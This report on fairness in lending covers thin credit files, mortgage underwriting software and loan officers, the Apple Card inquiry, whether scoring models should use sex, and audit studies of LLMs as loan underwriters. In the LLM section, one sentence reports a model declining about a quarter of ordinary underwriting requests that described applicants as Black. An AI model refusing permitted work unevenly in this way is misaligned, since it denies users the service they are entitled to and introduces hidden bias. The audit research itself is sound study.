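By the newest count, 7.0 million adults had no credit record in December 2020, and about 25 million more had a record that was too old or too sparse for the scoring model the CFPB used. The second figure depends on the model. According to the Minneapolis Fed, the makers of VantageScore 4.0 claim that it covers 94% of adults. The CFPB has not yet broken the new figures down by race or income, but Bakker and colleagues found that about 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, with little difference between groups.

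The corrected count makes missing records look like a smaller part of the problem. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) puts 63 million Americans in the subprime range, nine times the number with no credit record. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that scores are less accurate for many of these people too, because past defaults reduce accuracy.

### Adding rent and bank records

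Lenders could compensate for thin files by using other records, such as rent payments or the money moving through a bank account (cash-flow data). FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new financial technology, compared models with and without bank records in Zhao and Cochran's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025). The study started with 750,000 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and defined default as falling 90 days behind, or worse, within a year.

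Adding bank records to a machine learning model raised its AUC from 0.883 to 0.885. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning, with no new data, had raised the AUC by 0.018, about eight times as much. The table shows the share of people a lender would approve if it used the machine learning models and refused anyone with more than a 3% predicted chance of default.

| | Credit bureau data only | Bureau data plus bank records |
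|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.7% | 68.2% |
| Low-to-moderate income | 43.0% | 42.0% |
| Middle and upper income | 72.3% | 73.1% |
| Black or Hispanic | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| White | 71.5% | 71.9% |

The racial gap barely moved, and the income gap widened from 29.3 to 31.1 percentage points, even though accuracy improved more for the lower-income group. When Zhao and Cochran combined bank records with a conventional credit score in a logistic regression, the lower-income group's approval rate fell further, from 41.4% to 38.2%. Bureau data probably understate this group's average risk, consistent with what Bakker and colleagues found for people from poor families, whereas bank records show income and savings directly. The lower-income group did benefit from the models approving fewer people who went on to default.

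This is a weak test of the remedy for thin files. Everyone in the data had just opened an account, and most had good scores and above-average incomes. About 5,000 people had no conventional score or at most two accounts, too few for Zhao and Cochran to report results for them. They expect larger gains for such people, and estimate that lenders could use bank records to score 18 to 40 million adults who now lack a score. The upper figure is 80% of 50 million, a total that relies on the CFPB's original 2010 percentages. With the corrected 2020 total of 32 million, the upper figure would be about 26 million.

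Evidence from business lending is consistent with their expectation. FinRegLab (2025) studied more than 38,000 small business loans and found that cash-flow data helped most with young firms and owners short of money.

Zhao and Cochran used bank records that included rent payments among many other transactions, but did not test the effect of reporting rent to the credit bureaus. Reporting could help tenants who pay on time and hurt those who fall behind. Bakker and colleagues found that unpaid phone, television and energy bills are the most common source of serious delinquency among young adults. A tenant who struggles with those bills may also be late with the rent, so reporting late payments as well as on-time ones could lower some scores that are already low.

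### Deleting default records in Chile

Chile did the opposite and removed data from credit files. A 2012 law forced credit bureaus to stop reporting the existing defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of adults, whose unpaid debts came to less than about $5,000. Banks could still see these people's defaults on bank loans, but not their missed payments on store cards or their bounced cheques.

Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, used random forests to predict each borrower's cost to lenders with and without the deleted records. They then compared borrowing among people whose predicted cost rose, fell or stayed the same. Borrowing increased by 11.8% among people whose predicted cost fell, most of whom had defaults deleted, and dropped by 6.4% among people whose predicted cost rose. The second group was larger, so total borrowing across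 the two groups fell by 3.5%.

The largest increases in predicted cost fell on poorer people who didn't own homes and had never defaulted. Banks could no longer see the clean records that had distinguished them from otherwise similar defaulters. Total borrowing by lower-income people fell by 4.2%, a larger drop than for the average borrower, although many poorer defaulters gained from the law. Liberman and colleagues had no data on interest rates and did not try to value the protection that such a law gives to people who might default in the future.

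## Automated underwriting and human loan officers in US mortgage approvals

For most US mortgage applications, software recommends approving or refusing the loan, and then an employee of the lender decides. Researchers can therefore compare disparities in the software's recommendations with disparities in the employees' decisions. Their studies have reached very different conclusions about race, mainly because they adjust for different factors.

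### Denial odds in the public data

US lenders have long refused Black applicants nearly twice as often as White applicants. They refused 36.5% of Black and 20.1% of White applicants in 2004, and 30.3% and 15.8% in 2017, according to *Denial Rates by Race, Ethnicity, Sex, and National Origin* (2025) from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. These raw rates can't show whether lenders treat similar applicants differently.

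*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes an analysis by The Markup, a US news outlet that covers technology. Lenders reported 17 million applications for 2019 under HMDA, the mortgage disclosure law. The reporters kept about 2.4 million of these, all for conventional mortgages, which have no government insurance, to buy a home that the applicant would live in. They excluded applications that the applicant had withdrawn.

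They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted refusal from 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income). Compared with White applicants who matched on the other variables, Black applicants had 1.8 times the odds of refusal, Native American applicants 1.7 times, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants 1.5 times, and Latino applicants 1.4 times.

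The Markup described Black applicants as almost twice as likely to be refused, which slightly overstates the result because the 1.8 figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a White applicant has a 10% chance of refusal, the odds are 0.11. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.20 for a Black applicant, or a 16.7% chance.

In a simpler comparison, lenders also approved White applicants who earned less than $100,000 at higher rates than Black applicants who earned more than that, except among applicants with debt ratios of 50% or more.

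Lenders had long argued that debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios would explain such gaps, and the government had only recently added both to the public file. When the gaps remained with the ratios included, four trade groups objected that the analysis still lacked credit scores and histories. Lenders report the scores to the government, which withholds them from the public to protect applicants' privacy. The omission matters because the median score of Black applicants in 2019 was 694, nearly 60 points below that of White applicants. It also makes the public file less useful as a benchmark for fairness methods.

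*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) found that lenders denied 27.2% of Black and 12.1% of White home buyers in 2024. The gap narrowed to 7.8 percentage points among applicants to the same lender with similar incomes, loan amounts and loan types. Much of the reduction comes from comparing applicants to the same lender, because Black applicants apply more often to lenders with high denial rates.

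García and Garriga also estimated that the missing factors would have to be about 37% as strong as the factors they could observe to explain the remaining gap. They consider this plausible because credit scores predict default well.

### The same question with credit scores

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) analysed almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. They used the confidential version of the records, which includes credit scores and the underwriting software's recommendations.

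A loan officer helps the applicant gather pay slips, tax returns and bank statements, and the lender enters the details into an automated underwriting system. Nearly all lenders use the systems of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures loans to people with small down payments or lower credit scores. Each system uses a statistical model to estimate the risk of default and checks the loan against the programme's rules. The inputs include late payments, card balances, savings and the two ratios above, but not race or neighbourhood.

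An underwriter, usually in a separate department from the loan officer, then makes the decision. Underwriters can override the software in either direction, and many lenders add stricter standards of their own, called overlays.

| 2018–2019 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | 726 | 685 | 703 | 738 |
| Average debt-to-income ratio | 38.0% | 42.8% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
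| Software recommended refusal | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender refused | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |

If lenders had followed the software every time, the gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants would have been 8.5 percentage points. The actual gap was 9.1 points, so human decisions widened it by 0.6 points. However, they narrowed the ratio between the two rates, from 2.8 under the software's recommendations to 2.25. Human decisions had a larger effect on the gap for Asian applicants. The software recommended refusing them slightly less often than White applicants, but lenders refused them 1.2 points more often.

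Lenders often overrode the software, although the net effect on Black applicants was small. They disagreed with it on 15% of Black and 8% of White applications. Based on these rounded figures, lenders refused roughly 11% of the Black applicants whom the software approved, compared with 6% of the White ones. Where the software recommended refusal, lenders refused about 60% of Black and half of White applicants. Black applicants therefore fared worse in both cases. But the software recommended refusal for a far larger share of Black applicants, so lenders still approved a larger share of them against its recommendation, which offset much of the effect of the extra refusals.

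Bhutta and colleagues added controls in steps to see what explained the overrides. The table shows the gap in refusals that remained after each step, in percentage points relative to White applicants.

| Adjusted for | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Software's recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, both ratios, income, loan size, place and lender | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

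The automated underwriting recommendation explains about half of the gap for Black applicants, and all the controls together explain more than three-quarters. A study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, found remaining gaps of 2 to 3 points for Black and Hispanic applicants, according to National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist*.

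García and Garriga report a much larger gap, 6.6 points, between Black and White applicants who had the software's approval and applied to the same lender. But Martinez notes that the public file identifies only the system used, not its decision. In García and Garriga's table, lenders also refused just 9.1% of the White applicants whom the software had flagged, far below the half implied by the confidential data. They may have misread the code for the system's name as its decision.

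### What the last two points could be

The remaining gap of 2 points might come from prejudice or from risks missing from the confidential data, such as a lack of savings. Bhutta and colleagues tested for such risks using the software's recommendations, because the software can't take race into account. Among applicants who matched on all the controls, it recommended refusal 1.5 points more often for Black than for White applicants. Black applicants must therefore have differed in something that was in the software's data but not the economists'. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the difference was close to zero.

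The economists then measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, using only its decisions on White applicants. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 0.7 points in the least strict third of lenders and 3.8 points in the strictest third. Strict lenders also had fewer late payments on their FHA and veterans' loans, which suggests that their standards reduce risk.

Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point gap overstates disparate treatment. This is reasonable for Black applicants, but the same pattern could also arise if strict lenders leave more to their underwriters' judgement and those underwriters judge Black applicants more harshly. The argument is weaker for Asian applicants, because the software's results show almost no hidden difference in risk that would explain their 1.4-point gap.

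Earlier data support the view that bias in approvals has declined. Munnell and colleagues used detailed lender files from Boston in the early 1990s and found unexplained gaps of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants. Both automated underwriting and closer scrutiny of lenders spread after that study, so comparing the two results can't show how much of the decline came from software.

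Loan officers can also affect an application before the lender decides on it. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers more often reported delayed closings and having to redo paperwork, even after Bhutta and colleagues adjusted for borrower and loan characteristics. Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. These problems could partly reflect poorer help from staff.

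The study leaves out withdrawn and incomplete applications, which are common. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process* (Meehan and Park, 2025) therefore counts them as separate ways an application can end without a loan, alongside refusals and loans that borrowers turned down. According to the mortgage data company iEmergent, refusals fell slightly in 2025, but about 40% of applications from White applicants and more than 50% from Black applicants did not end in a loan. Some of these applicants will have got a loan through another application, which the data count separately.

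### Prices on loans that someone else guarantees

Approval decisions are hard to judge because lenders may have legitimate reasons that the data don't record. Prices on government-backed loans are easier to judge. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac buys a mortgage, it takes on the risk of default and charges for it based on a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios. The FHA insures lenders against default.

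Suppose two people borrow $200,000 each and fall into the same cell of the grid. The lender pays the same charge on both loans, and Fannie Mae covers the loss if either defaults. If one borrower pays 4.25% and the other 4.33%, the extra $160 a year isn't compensation for default risk. The lender still bears some of that risk, because Fannie Mae can make it buy back a loan that broke Fannie Mae's rules.

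In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022), Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared borrowers with equivalent risk. Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly higher rates on Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and FHA loans, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The extra cost totalled more than $450 million a year.

Here too, economists disagree about what to adjust for. Borrowers can pay an upfront fee, called points, in return for a lower interest rate. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reported that Federal Reserve economists found Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points higher than White borrowers, but also paid fewer points, which offset the difference. Someone who compares only rates would count the higher rates as a disparity.

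Other studies still find a gap after accounting for upfront charges. In the 2018–2019 data, Bhutta and colleagues found unexplained differences of $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan, plus $40 to $80 in upfront fees. The FDIC study estimated that Black buyers paid an extra $1,583 on a $200,000 conventional mortgage and $542 on an FHA loan.

### Lenders with and without face-to-face contact

Fintech lenders take applications online, with little or no personal contact. If prejudice in meetings between staff and customers causes the disparities, fintech lenders should have smaller disparities. Early drafts by Bartlett and colleagues seemed to confirm this prediction, reporting a 40% smaller gap in interest rates at fintech lenders and no discrimination in their approvals.

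The published article is more cautious. It found that the rate gap at fintech lenders was similar to the gap at other lenders on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but smaller on FHA loans from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. A later study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute found little or no gap in loan terms at fintech lenders, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending*.

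Bhutta and colleagues found that the unexplained approval gap between Black and White applicants was larger at fintech lenders (3.9 percentage points) than at other lenders (2.0 points), the opposite of what the early drafts suggested. The gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants did not differ significantly between the two kinds of lender.

Comparisons of online and face-to-face lenders test the effect of meeting the customer. They can't show whether software is fairer than people, because both kinds of lender use much the same underwriting software. Online lenders can still charge more to people who are unlikely to shop around, and a pricing model could learn to identify them.

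### How an even-handed rule produces a gap

The studies can all be right, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 640, which excludes 100 members of A and 300 of B. In a second version of the example, an underwriter makes exceptions for 20 of the excluded members of A.

| | Software applies the rule | Underwriter makes 20 exceptions |
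|---|---|---|
| Refused in group A | 10% | 8% |
| Refused in group B | 30% | 30% |
| Gap among all applicants | 20 points | 22 points |
| Gap among applicants below 640 | 0 points | 20 points |

A journalist without applicants' credit scores would find a large gap in approval rates whether loan officers made exceptions to the 640 cutoff or software applied it evenly, and couldn't tell which had happened. A researcher with the scores could compare applicants below 640 and see any exceptions, but would find no gap among them if the software had applied the cutoff evenly.

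If 70 of the 100 excluded members of A and 255 of the 300 excluded members of B would have repaid, the rule rejects a far larger share of B's good borrowers and is a worse guide to risk in B than in A. Comparing people with the same score still gives a gap of zero, so adjusting for the score removes the disparity that a critic of the rule objects to.

The Markup can be right that the algorithms of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac help drive the gap even if Bhutta and colleagues are right that disparate treatment contributes little. By Bhutta and colleagues' own figures, the software's recommendations alone produce a gap of 8.5 points. Their study examined only whether lenders treated applicants with the same risk factors differently, and left open whether lenders were justified in using every factor.

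Debt is another such factor. García and Garriga found that refusal rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points when the debt-to-income ratio reaches 50%. The ratio depends on interest rates as well as on the applicant. A household with an income of $6,000 a month, $500 in other monthly debt payments and a $400,000 mortgage would have a ratio of 36.4% at a 3% interest rate and 52.7% at 7%. The limit applies to everybody, but Black applicants have higher ratios on average, so a larger share of them are close to it.

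The remaining dispute is over whether the inputs measure risk fairly. The evidence on thin files is mixed, since credit scores don't seem to overstate Black borrowers' risk on average but are less accurate for minority applicants.

The inputs can also change. Fannie Mae's software did not use rent payments in 2018 and 2019 but began using them in 2021. A tenant with a thin credit file and years of on-time rent could have received different recommendations from the two versions. A study that adjusts for the recommendation would treat both recommendations as equally correct.

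Bhutta and colleagues suggest that lenders' strict overlays may also have a disparate impact, even when lenders apply them to everyone, and may not be fully justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. Borrowers at strict lenders repay better, which supports a business justification, but much of the benefit from avoiding defaults goes to the government insurer, while the refusals harm the applicants.

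## The Apple Card investigation and models that ignore sex

US mortgage lenders record applicants' race and sex, so researchers can compare groups, but other lenders are generally not allowed to ask for this information. A disparity between women and men in credit cards or personal loans may therefore become public only when customers compare their offers, as some couples did with Apple Card in November 2019.

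### Two couples and 400,000 applicants

Apple launched the Apple Card in August 2019 with Goldman Sachs, which set the credit policy and made the lending decisions. On 7 November, David Heinemeier Hansson, a technology entrepreneur, began complaining on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score, according to DP Tribune's *New York's Department of Financial Services says Apple Card program didn't violate fair lending laws*. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's, although the couple had no separate accounts or assets (PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* reprints the post).

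Hansson blamed the algorithm after a customer service agent could not tell him why the limits differed. Goldman answered that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Within days the bank looked at both couples' files again and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before asking for a higher limit.

The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an inquiry and published its findings in March 2021 in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation*. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the launch to the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The Department found no evidence of disparate treatment or of unlawful disparate impact.

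The bank also had to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the Department. It cited credit scores, debts, income, missed payments and the share of existing credit limits in use, and the Department judged the decisions consistent with the bank's policy. The spouses' credit files differed more than the couples had realised. Sometimes only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. Someone with only one or two cards can get worse terms than someone with a fuller credit file, even if they always pay on time.

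Many of the couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but it does not. Apple Card applicants could count a spouse's income but not a spouse's credit history. They also could not add a spouse to an account as an authorised user, so each spouse had to apply separately.

The Department did criticise the bank's treatment of customers. Federal law required lenders to explain refusals but not low credit limits. The bank was working to launch deadlines and seemed unprepared for applicants who were surprised by their terms. Goldman and Apple later published an explanation of how they set terms. In June 2020 they also started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps towards approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had got the card.

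### Why neither test settles the matter

Two couples with very different credit limits are very weak evidence of bias against women. Suppose 10,000 couples apply to a lender that ignores sex, and in 2% of them one spouse gets at least ten times the other's limit because their credit files differ. If husbands and wives are equally likely to get the higher limit, the husband has it in about 100 of those 200 couples. Any of those husbands could post a true and alarming story. The roughly 100 wives with the higher limit could too, but their stories would probably spread less because they would not fit a familiar pattern. Even if far more husbands than wives had the higher limit, the cause could be either the lender or differences in their files.

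The regression is much better evidence, but on a narrower point. It can detect a hidden rule that gives women lower limits, or staff who judge them more harshly, but not a model that underrates women through its permitted inputs. Adjusting for all of those inputs hides the effect, just as adjusting for credit scores hid the effect of the 640 cutoff in the mortgage example. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about audits of automated lenders in general. The Department did not publish the variables it adjusted for or the size of any remaining gap. It also did not report comparing how well women and men repaid, which could have revealed a model that underrates women.

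Suppose 1,000 husbands and 1,000 wives are equally reliable borrowers, but 600 of the husbands and 300 of the wives have their names on a mortgage. If a lender gives a limit of $10,000 to people named on a mortgage and $4,000 to everyone else, husbands get $7,600 on average and wives get $5,800. A regression that adjusts for being named on a mortgage finds no gap between husbands and wives. But because they are equally reliable, the whole $1,800 difference comes from the lender's rule and whose names couples put on their mortgages.

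The Department accepted the general point. It wrote that lenders may lawfully use income, assets and credit history, but that these variables often reflect past discrimination. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, women typically needed a male co-signer to borrow.

### What happens when a lender leaves sex out

Goldman's defence assumes that a model without sex as an input can't treat women unfairly. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested this assumption in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), using public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender that had recorded its customers' sex. They trained logistic regression and machine learning models on records from more than 300,000 borrowers and simulated lending under three kinds of law.

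They measured discrimination as the gap between women and men in positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. If approved women repay more often than approved men, the lender is holding women to a higher standard. Ovchinnikov gives the main figures in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*.

| What the law lets a lender do | Example | Result in the simulation |
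|---|---|---|
| Collect sex and use it in the model | Singapore | Smaller gap and higher profit than under a ban |
| Collect sex, but not use it as an input | European Union | Lenders can narrow the gap by rebalancing the training data, usually at some cost in profit |
| Neither | United States | Gap nearly 2.8 times as large as with sex in the model, and profit about 0.25% lower |

In a simulation described in Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, access to data on applicants' sex cut women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% and left men's unchanged. Machine learning models had smaller gaps between women and men than logistic regression did.

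In data like these, women repay better than men with similar files, but they are a minority of past borrowers (Ovchinnikov puts the worldwide average at about 20%). A pooled model, which is fitted to all borrowers together without using sex as an input, therefore mostly reflects how men repay. Suppose a lender knows only applicants' years of work experience. Its records cover 800 men and 200 women, and the women tend to have less experience.

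| Experience | Men | Women | Pooled estimate of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 400, of whom 10% default | 60, of whom 4% default | 9.2% |
| Three years | 400, of whom 17% default | 140, of whom 8% default | 14.7% |

With the break-even point of 14.3% from the earlier loan example, the lender refuses everyone with three years' experience. It approves 50% of the men and 30% of the women, turning away 140 women with an 8% chance of default while accepting men with a 10% chance. Approved women repay 96% of the time and approved men 90%. If the model includes sex, the lender also approves the 140 women. Nothing changes for the men, and the gap in repayment falls from 6 points to 3.2.

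The same example shows why rebalancing costs money. If the lender drops 600 men at random from the training data, the estimated default risk for applicants with three years' experience falls to 11.8%, and they all get loans. That includes men with a 17% chance of default, on whom the lender loses about 2 cents per dollar.

A model with hundreds of variables can do better than this because it can partly infer which borrowers are women. Fuster and colleagues tested for this effect, called triangulation, in mortgages. Kelley and colleagues trained a separate model to predict borrowers' sex, and it was right up to 91% of the time. Always guessing "man" would have been right 80% of the time, since there were four men for every woman. Using the predicted sex in place of the recorded sex reduced the gap by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%.

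So the other variables held plenty of information about sex, but the models without sex didn't make full use of it. Training rewards accuracy over all borrowers, most of whom are men. Kelley and colleagues add that removing sex changes which other variables end up in the model. A variable that predicts default only in combination with sex looks useless without it, so the developer's selection procedure discards it.

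These are simulated decisions on one lender's records, so the sizes of the effects may differ elsewhere, but evidence from real lending supports their direction. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019), in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, found that removing sex from a scoring model for car loans at a European bank did not affect its accuracy but changed the proportions of women and men it accepted. When AB Bank Zambia added sex to its microloan scorecard, more women got credit within the bank's existing risk appetite, according to CGAP's *Gender Intentional Credit Scoring* (2024).

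### The same ban can help one group and hurt another

The best evidence from the United States comes from Coots and colleagues, who studied 79,251 personal loans that an online platform made in 2019. The platform's software approved and priced the loans without human involvement or data on race or sex. For the audit, the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names. The researchers compared the lender's annual return on each group's loans. If a lender prices risk accurately, returns should be about equal across groups, because riskier borrowers pay higher rates.

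Returns were higher on women's loans than on men's, so women were paying too much for the risk they posed. Returns were lowest on Black borrowers' loans. The researchers checked two other explanations for these gaps. Lenders often want a higher return on riskier loans, but men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups, so that preference would have made their loans more profitable. The gaps also persisted in a simulation in which everyone took the first offer, so differences in how hard people shop for a loan didn't explain them either.

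The researchers did not have the platform's own risk score, so they rebuilt one from the platform's variables. Without race and sex, the rebuilt model slightly overestimated women's risk and substantially underestimated Black borrowers' risk. When they added both traits, AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, but the lending decisions changed.

| | Annual return on the loans | Change in approval rate with race and sex in the model | Change in average interest rate |
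|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 points | about zero |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Black borrowers | 7.7% | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers | 8.3% to 8.8% | +1 point | about zero |

So leaving out a protected characteristic can help or hurt the group the law means to protect. Relative to their actual repayment, it costs women money at this lender and saves Black borrowers money. The result for Black borrowers fits what Bakker and colleagues found for credit scores.

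### Policing the inputs

In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis argues more broadly that fair lending law is wrong to judge an algorithm by its list of inputs, because many ordinary variables together predict the trait the law has removed. Gillis used the other variables in Boston mortgage applications to predict whether applicants were older or younger than the local median (AUC 0.84) and their marital status (AUC 0.90). Newer kinds of data probably reveal more. Kelly and Mirpourian, cited in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), found that phone hardware and network data are closely tied to gender.

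Gillis sees no workable way to define proxies so that they could be banned as well. Race was easier to predict from standard mortgage variables than from postcodes, the classic example of a proxy, and postcodes also carry information about risk, such as swings in local house prices. Limiting lenders to a short list of approved variables would be easier to enforce, but it would reduce accuracy and exclude people without conventional credit histories from credit.

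Excluding the trait can even create a gap in predicted default between equally creditworthy groups. In one of Gillis's examples, ability is spread equally across two groups and lowers default, but the lender sees only whether applicants went to college, and colleges discriminate against the minority. Suppose half of each group has high ability and a 5% chance of default, and the rest have a 20% chance. Among people with high ability, 80% of the majority and 40% of the minority went to college, and nobody else did. If the minority makes up a fifth of borrowers, a model without race predicts an average default rate of 12.0% for the majority and 14.4% for the minority. A model with race raises its default estimate less for minority applicants who didn't go to college, and correctly predicts an average of 12.5% for both groups.

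Gillis does not claim that including the trait always narrows gaps, and the figures for Black borrowers above show that it may not. The age and marital status results show that a model could reconstruct a trait, but not that doing so would improve its predictions. Fuster and colleagues found that reconstructing race did little to improve predictions of mortgage default.

A simple objection to all this is that using a protected characteristic is itself discrimination. In the work-experience example, a man and a woman each with three years' experience submit identical forms, and the lender refuses him because other men default more often, even though he may be a good risk. The law protects him as an individual, and Gillis acknowledges that a lender in the United States probably can't defend such a rule by showing that it improves prediction. A Finnish tribunal has also ruled against a lender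 that scored applicants by sex.

Letting lenders use sex for good purposes would also be harder to police than banning its use. Andrew Selbst, a law professor quoted in MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), warned that bad actors would add race and sex to their models and discriminate freely. He also worried that a model with two sex categories would misjudge transgender and nonbinary applicants and harm them.

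Anyone who wants sex in the model because it makes predictions more accurate also has to address race, since including race for the same reason would raise Black borrowers' interest rates and cut their approvals. A supporter could reply that the aim is to help disadvantaged groups rather than to be accurate, but then accuracy no longer justifies charging men more. Defenders of the ban also face a problem. Coots and colleagues think that overcharging women relative to their risk could count as disparate impact, and the direct way to correct it, using sex in the model, is disparate treatment.

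Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead. They would run a lender's pricing rule on a fixed set of hypothetical borrowers and check whether similar people get similar prices, and whether gaps grow or shrink relative to a baseline such as the lender's previous method. Gillis leaves open who counts as similar and how large a gap is too large. When US lenders test their own cards and personal loans, those not allowed to ask customers' sex have to guess it, usually from first names.

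## Large language models as loan underwriters: the experiments

The scoring models covered so far learned from records of past loans, so a gap between groups in their scores may reflect a gap in repayment. Developers instead train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to predict the next word in web pages, books and other text, and then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. An LLM can still produce a decision on a mortgage application, but if the word "Black" in the application changes that decision, the change comes from associations in its training text, not from data on who repaid.

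Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suggest that a language model may absorb open prejudice from its training text, for example from social media, and may also pick up statistical links between race and credit and treat race as a sign of risk. They found no clean way to separate the two. The training text also includes the US laws against lending discrimination, so one can't predict from the training data alone which way a model will lean.

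### Identical applications

Researchers test for such associations with a method from hiring studies, in which employers receive identical résumés under names typical of Black or White Americans. For lending, they write an application with details such as income and loan amount, then submit it to the model twice, with no memory carried over between requests, changing only the applicant's stated race or a cue to it. Both applications describe the same borrower, so the model's responses should not differ, and any consistent difference is bias amplification, regardless of the groups' average repayment rates.

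The early study is Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, with two races and three credit scores (640, 715 and 790). They asked for a decision and an interest rate between 3% and 10%. They ran the tests in April 2024 on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which newer models have since replaced. These are the gaps between Black and White applicants for their main model, GPT-4 Turbo:

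| Cue to race | Approval rate, Black applicants | Interest rate, Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Race stated, with an instruction to "use no bias" | no gap | 0.14 points higher |
| Typically Black or White name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with the state's highest or lowest share of Black residents | no significant gap | 0.06 points higher |

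Bowen and colleagues also expressed the gaps in credit score points. A credit score 61 points higher raised GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher to offset the 8.5-percentage-point gap. Averaged across the models, offsetting the gaps took about 52 points for approval and a little over 20 for the interest rate.

The racial gaps were larger for riskier applicants. At a credit score of 654, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 13.3 percentage points less often and quoted them rates 0.47 percentage points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, a rate of 5.88% instead of 5.41% adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

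All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval gaps varied, partly because some models rejected almost no one. Meta's Llama 3 8B approved every application, so it had no approval gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered 74% of the requests that described the applicant as Black and nearly all of those that described the applicant as White. A lender relying on it would have had a backlog of unanswered applications, mostly from Black applicants, which a comparison of approval rates would not show.

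To see whether the higher rates reflected real risk, Bowen and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 approved loans with the borrowers' true credit scores. Without race in the file, its rates for Black borrowers were no longer significantly higher after adjusting for credit score and the two debt ratios. With race in the file, they were 0.43 points higher after the same adjustment. Black borrowers had not fallen behind significantly more often, so Bowen and colleagues concluded that the extra charge was probably unprofitable. That conclusion is weak because the estimated difference in late payment has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, according to slides on the study by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), and about 10% of all the borrowers fell behind. In the much larger dataset of Bakker and colleagues, Black borrowers repaid less often than White borrowers with the same score.

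### One model, six results

Later experiments mostly used weaker cues and found smaller gaps, with one large exception. Cook and Kazinnik tested five publicly downloadable models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They either stated the applicant's race or implied it through the university attended: Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has almost no Black students. With a full financial profile, all five models quoted higher rates to Black applicants, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points when the file stated race and 0.01 to 0.16 when it named the university. With only a credit score in the file, one of the models, Command R, instead quoted Black applicants rates 0.97 percentage points lower.

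In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used names to signal race in 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications and found no racial gap in approvals by three open models. Google's Gemma 3 approved 27.3% of applications with typically White names and 27.1% of those with typically Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

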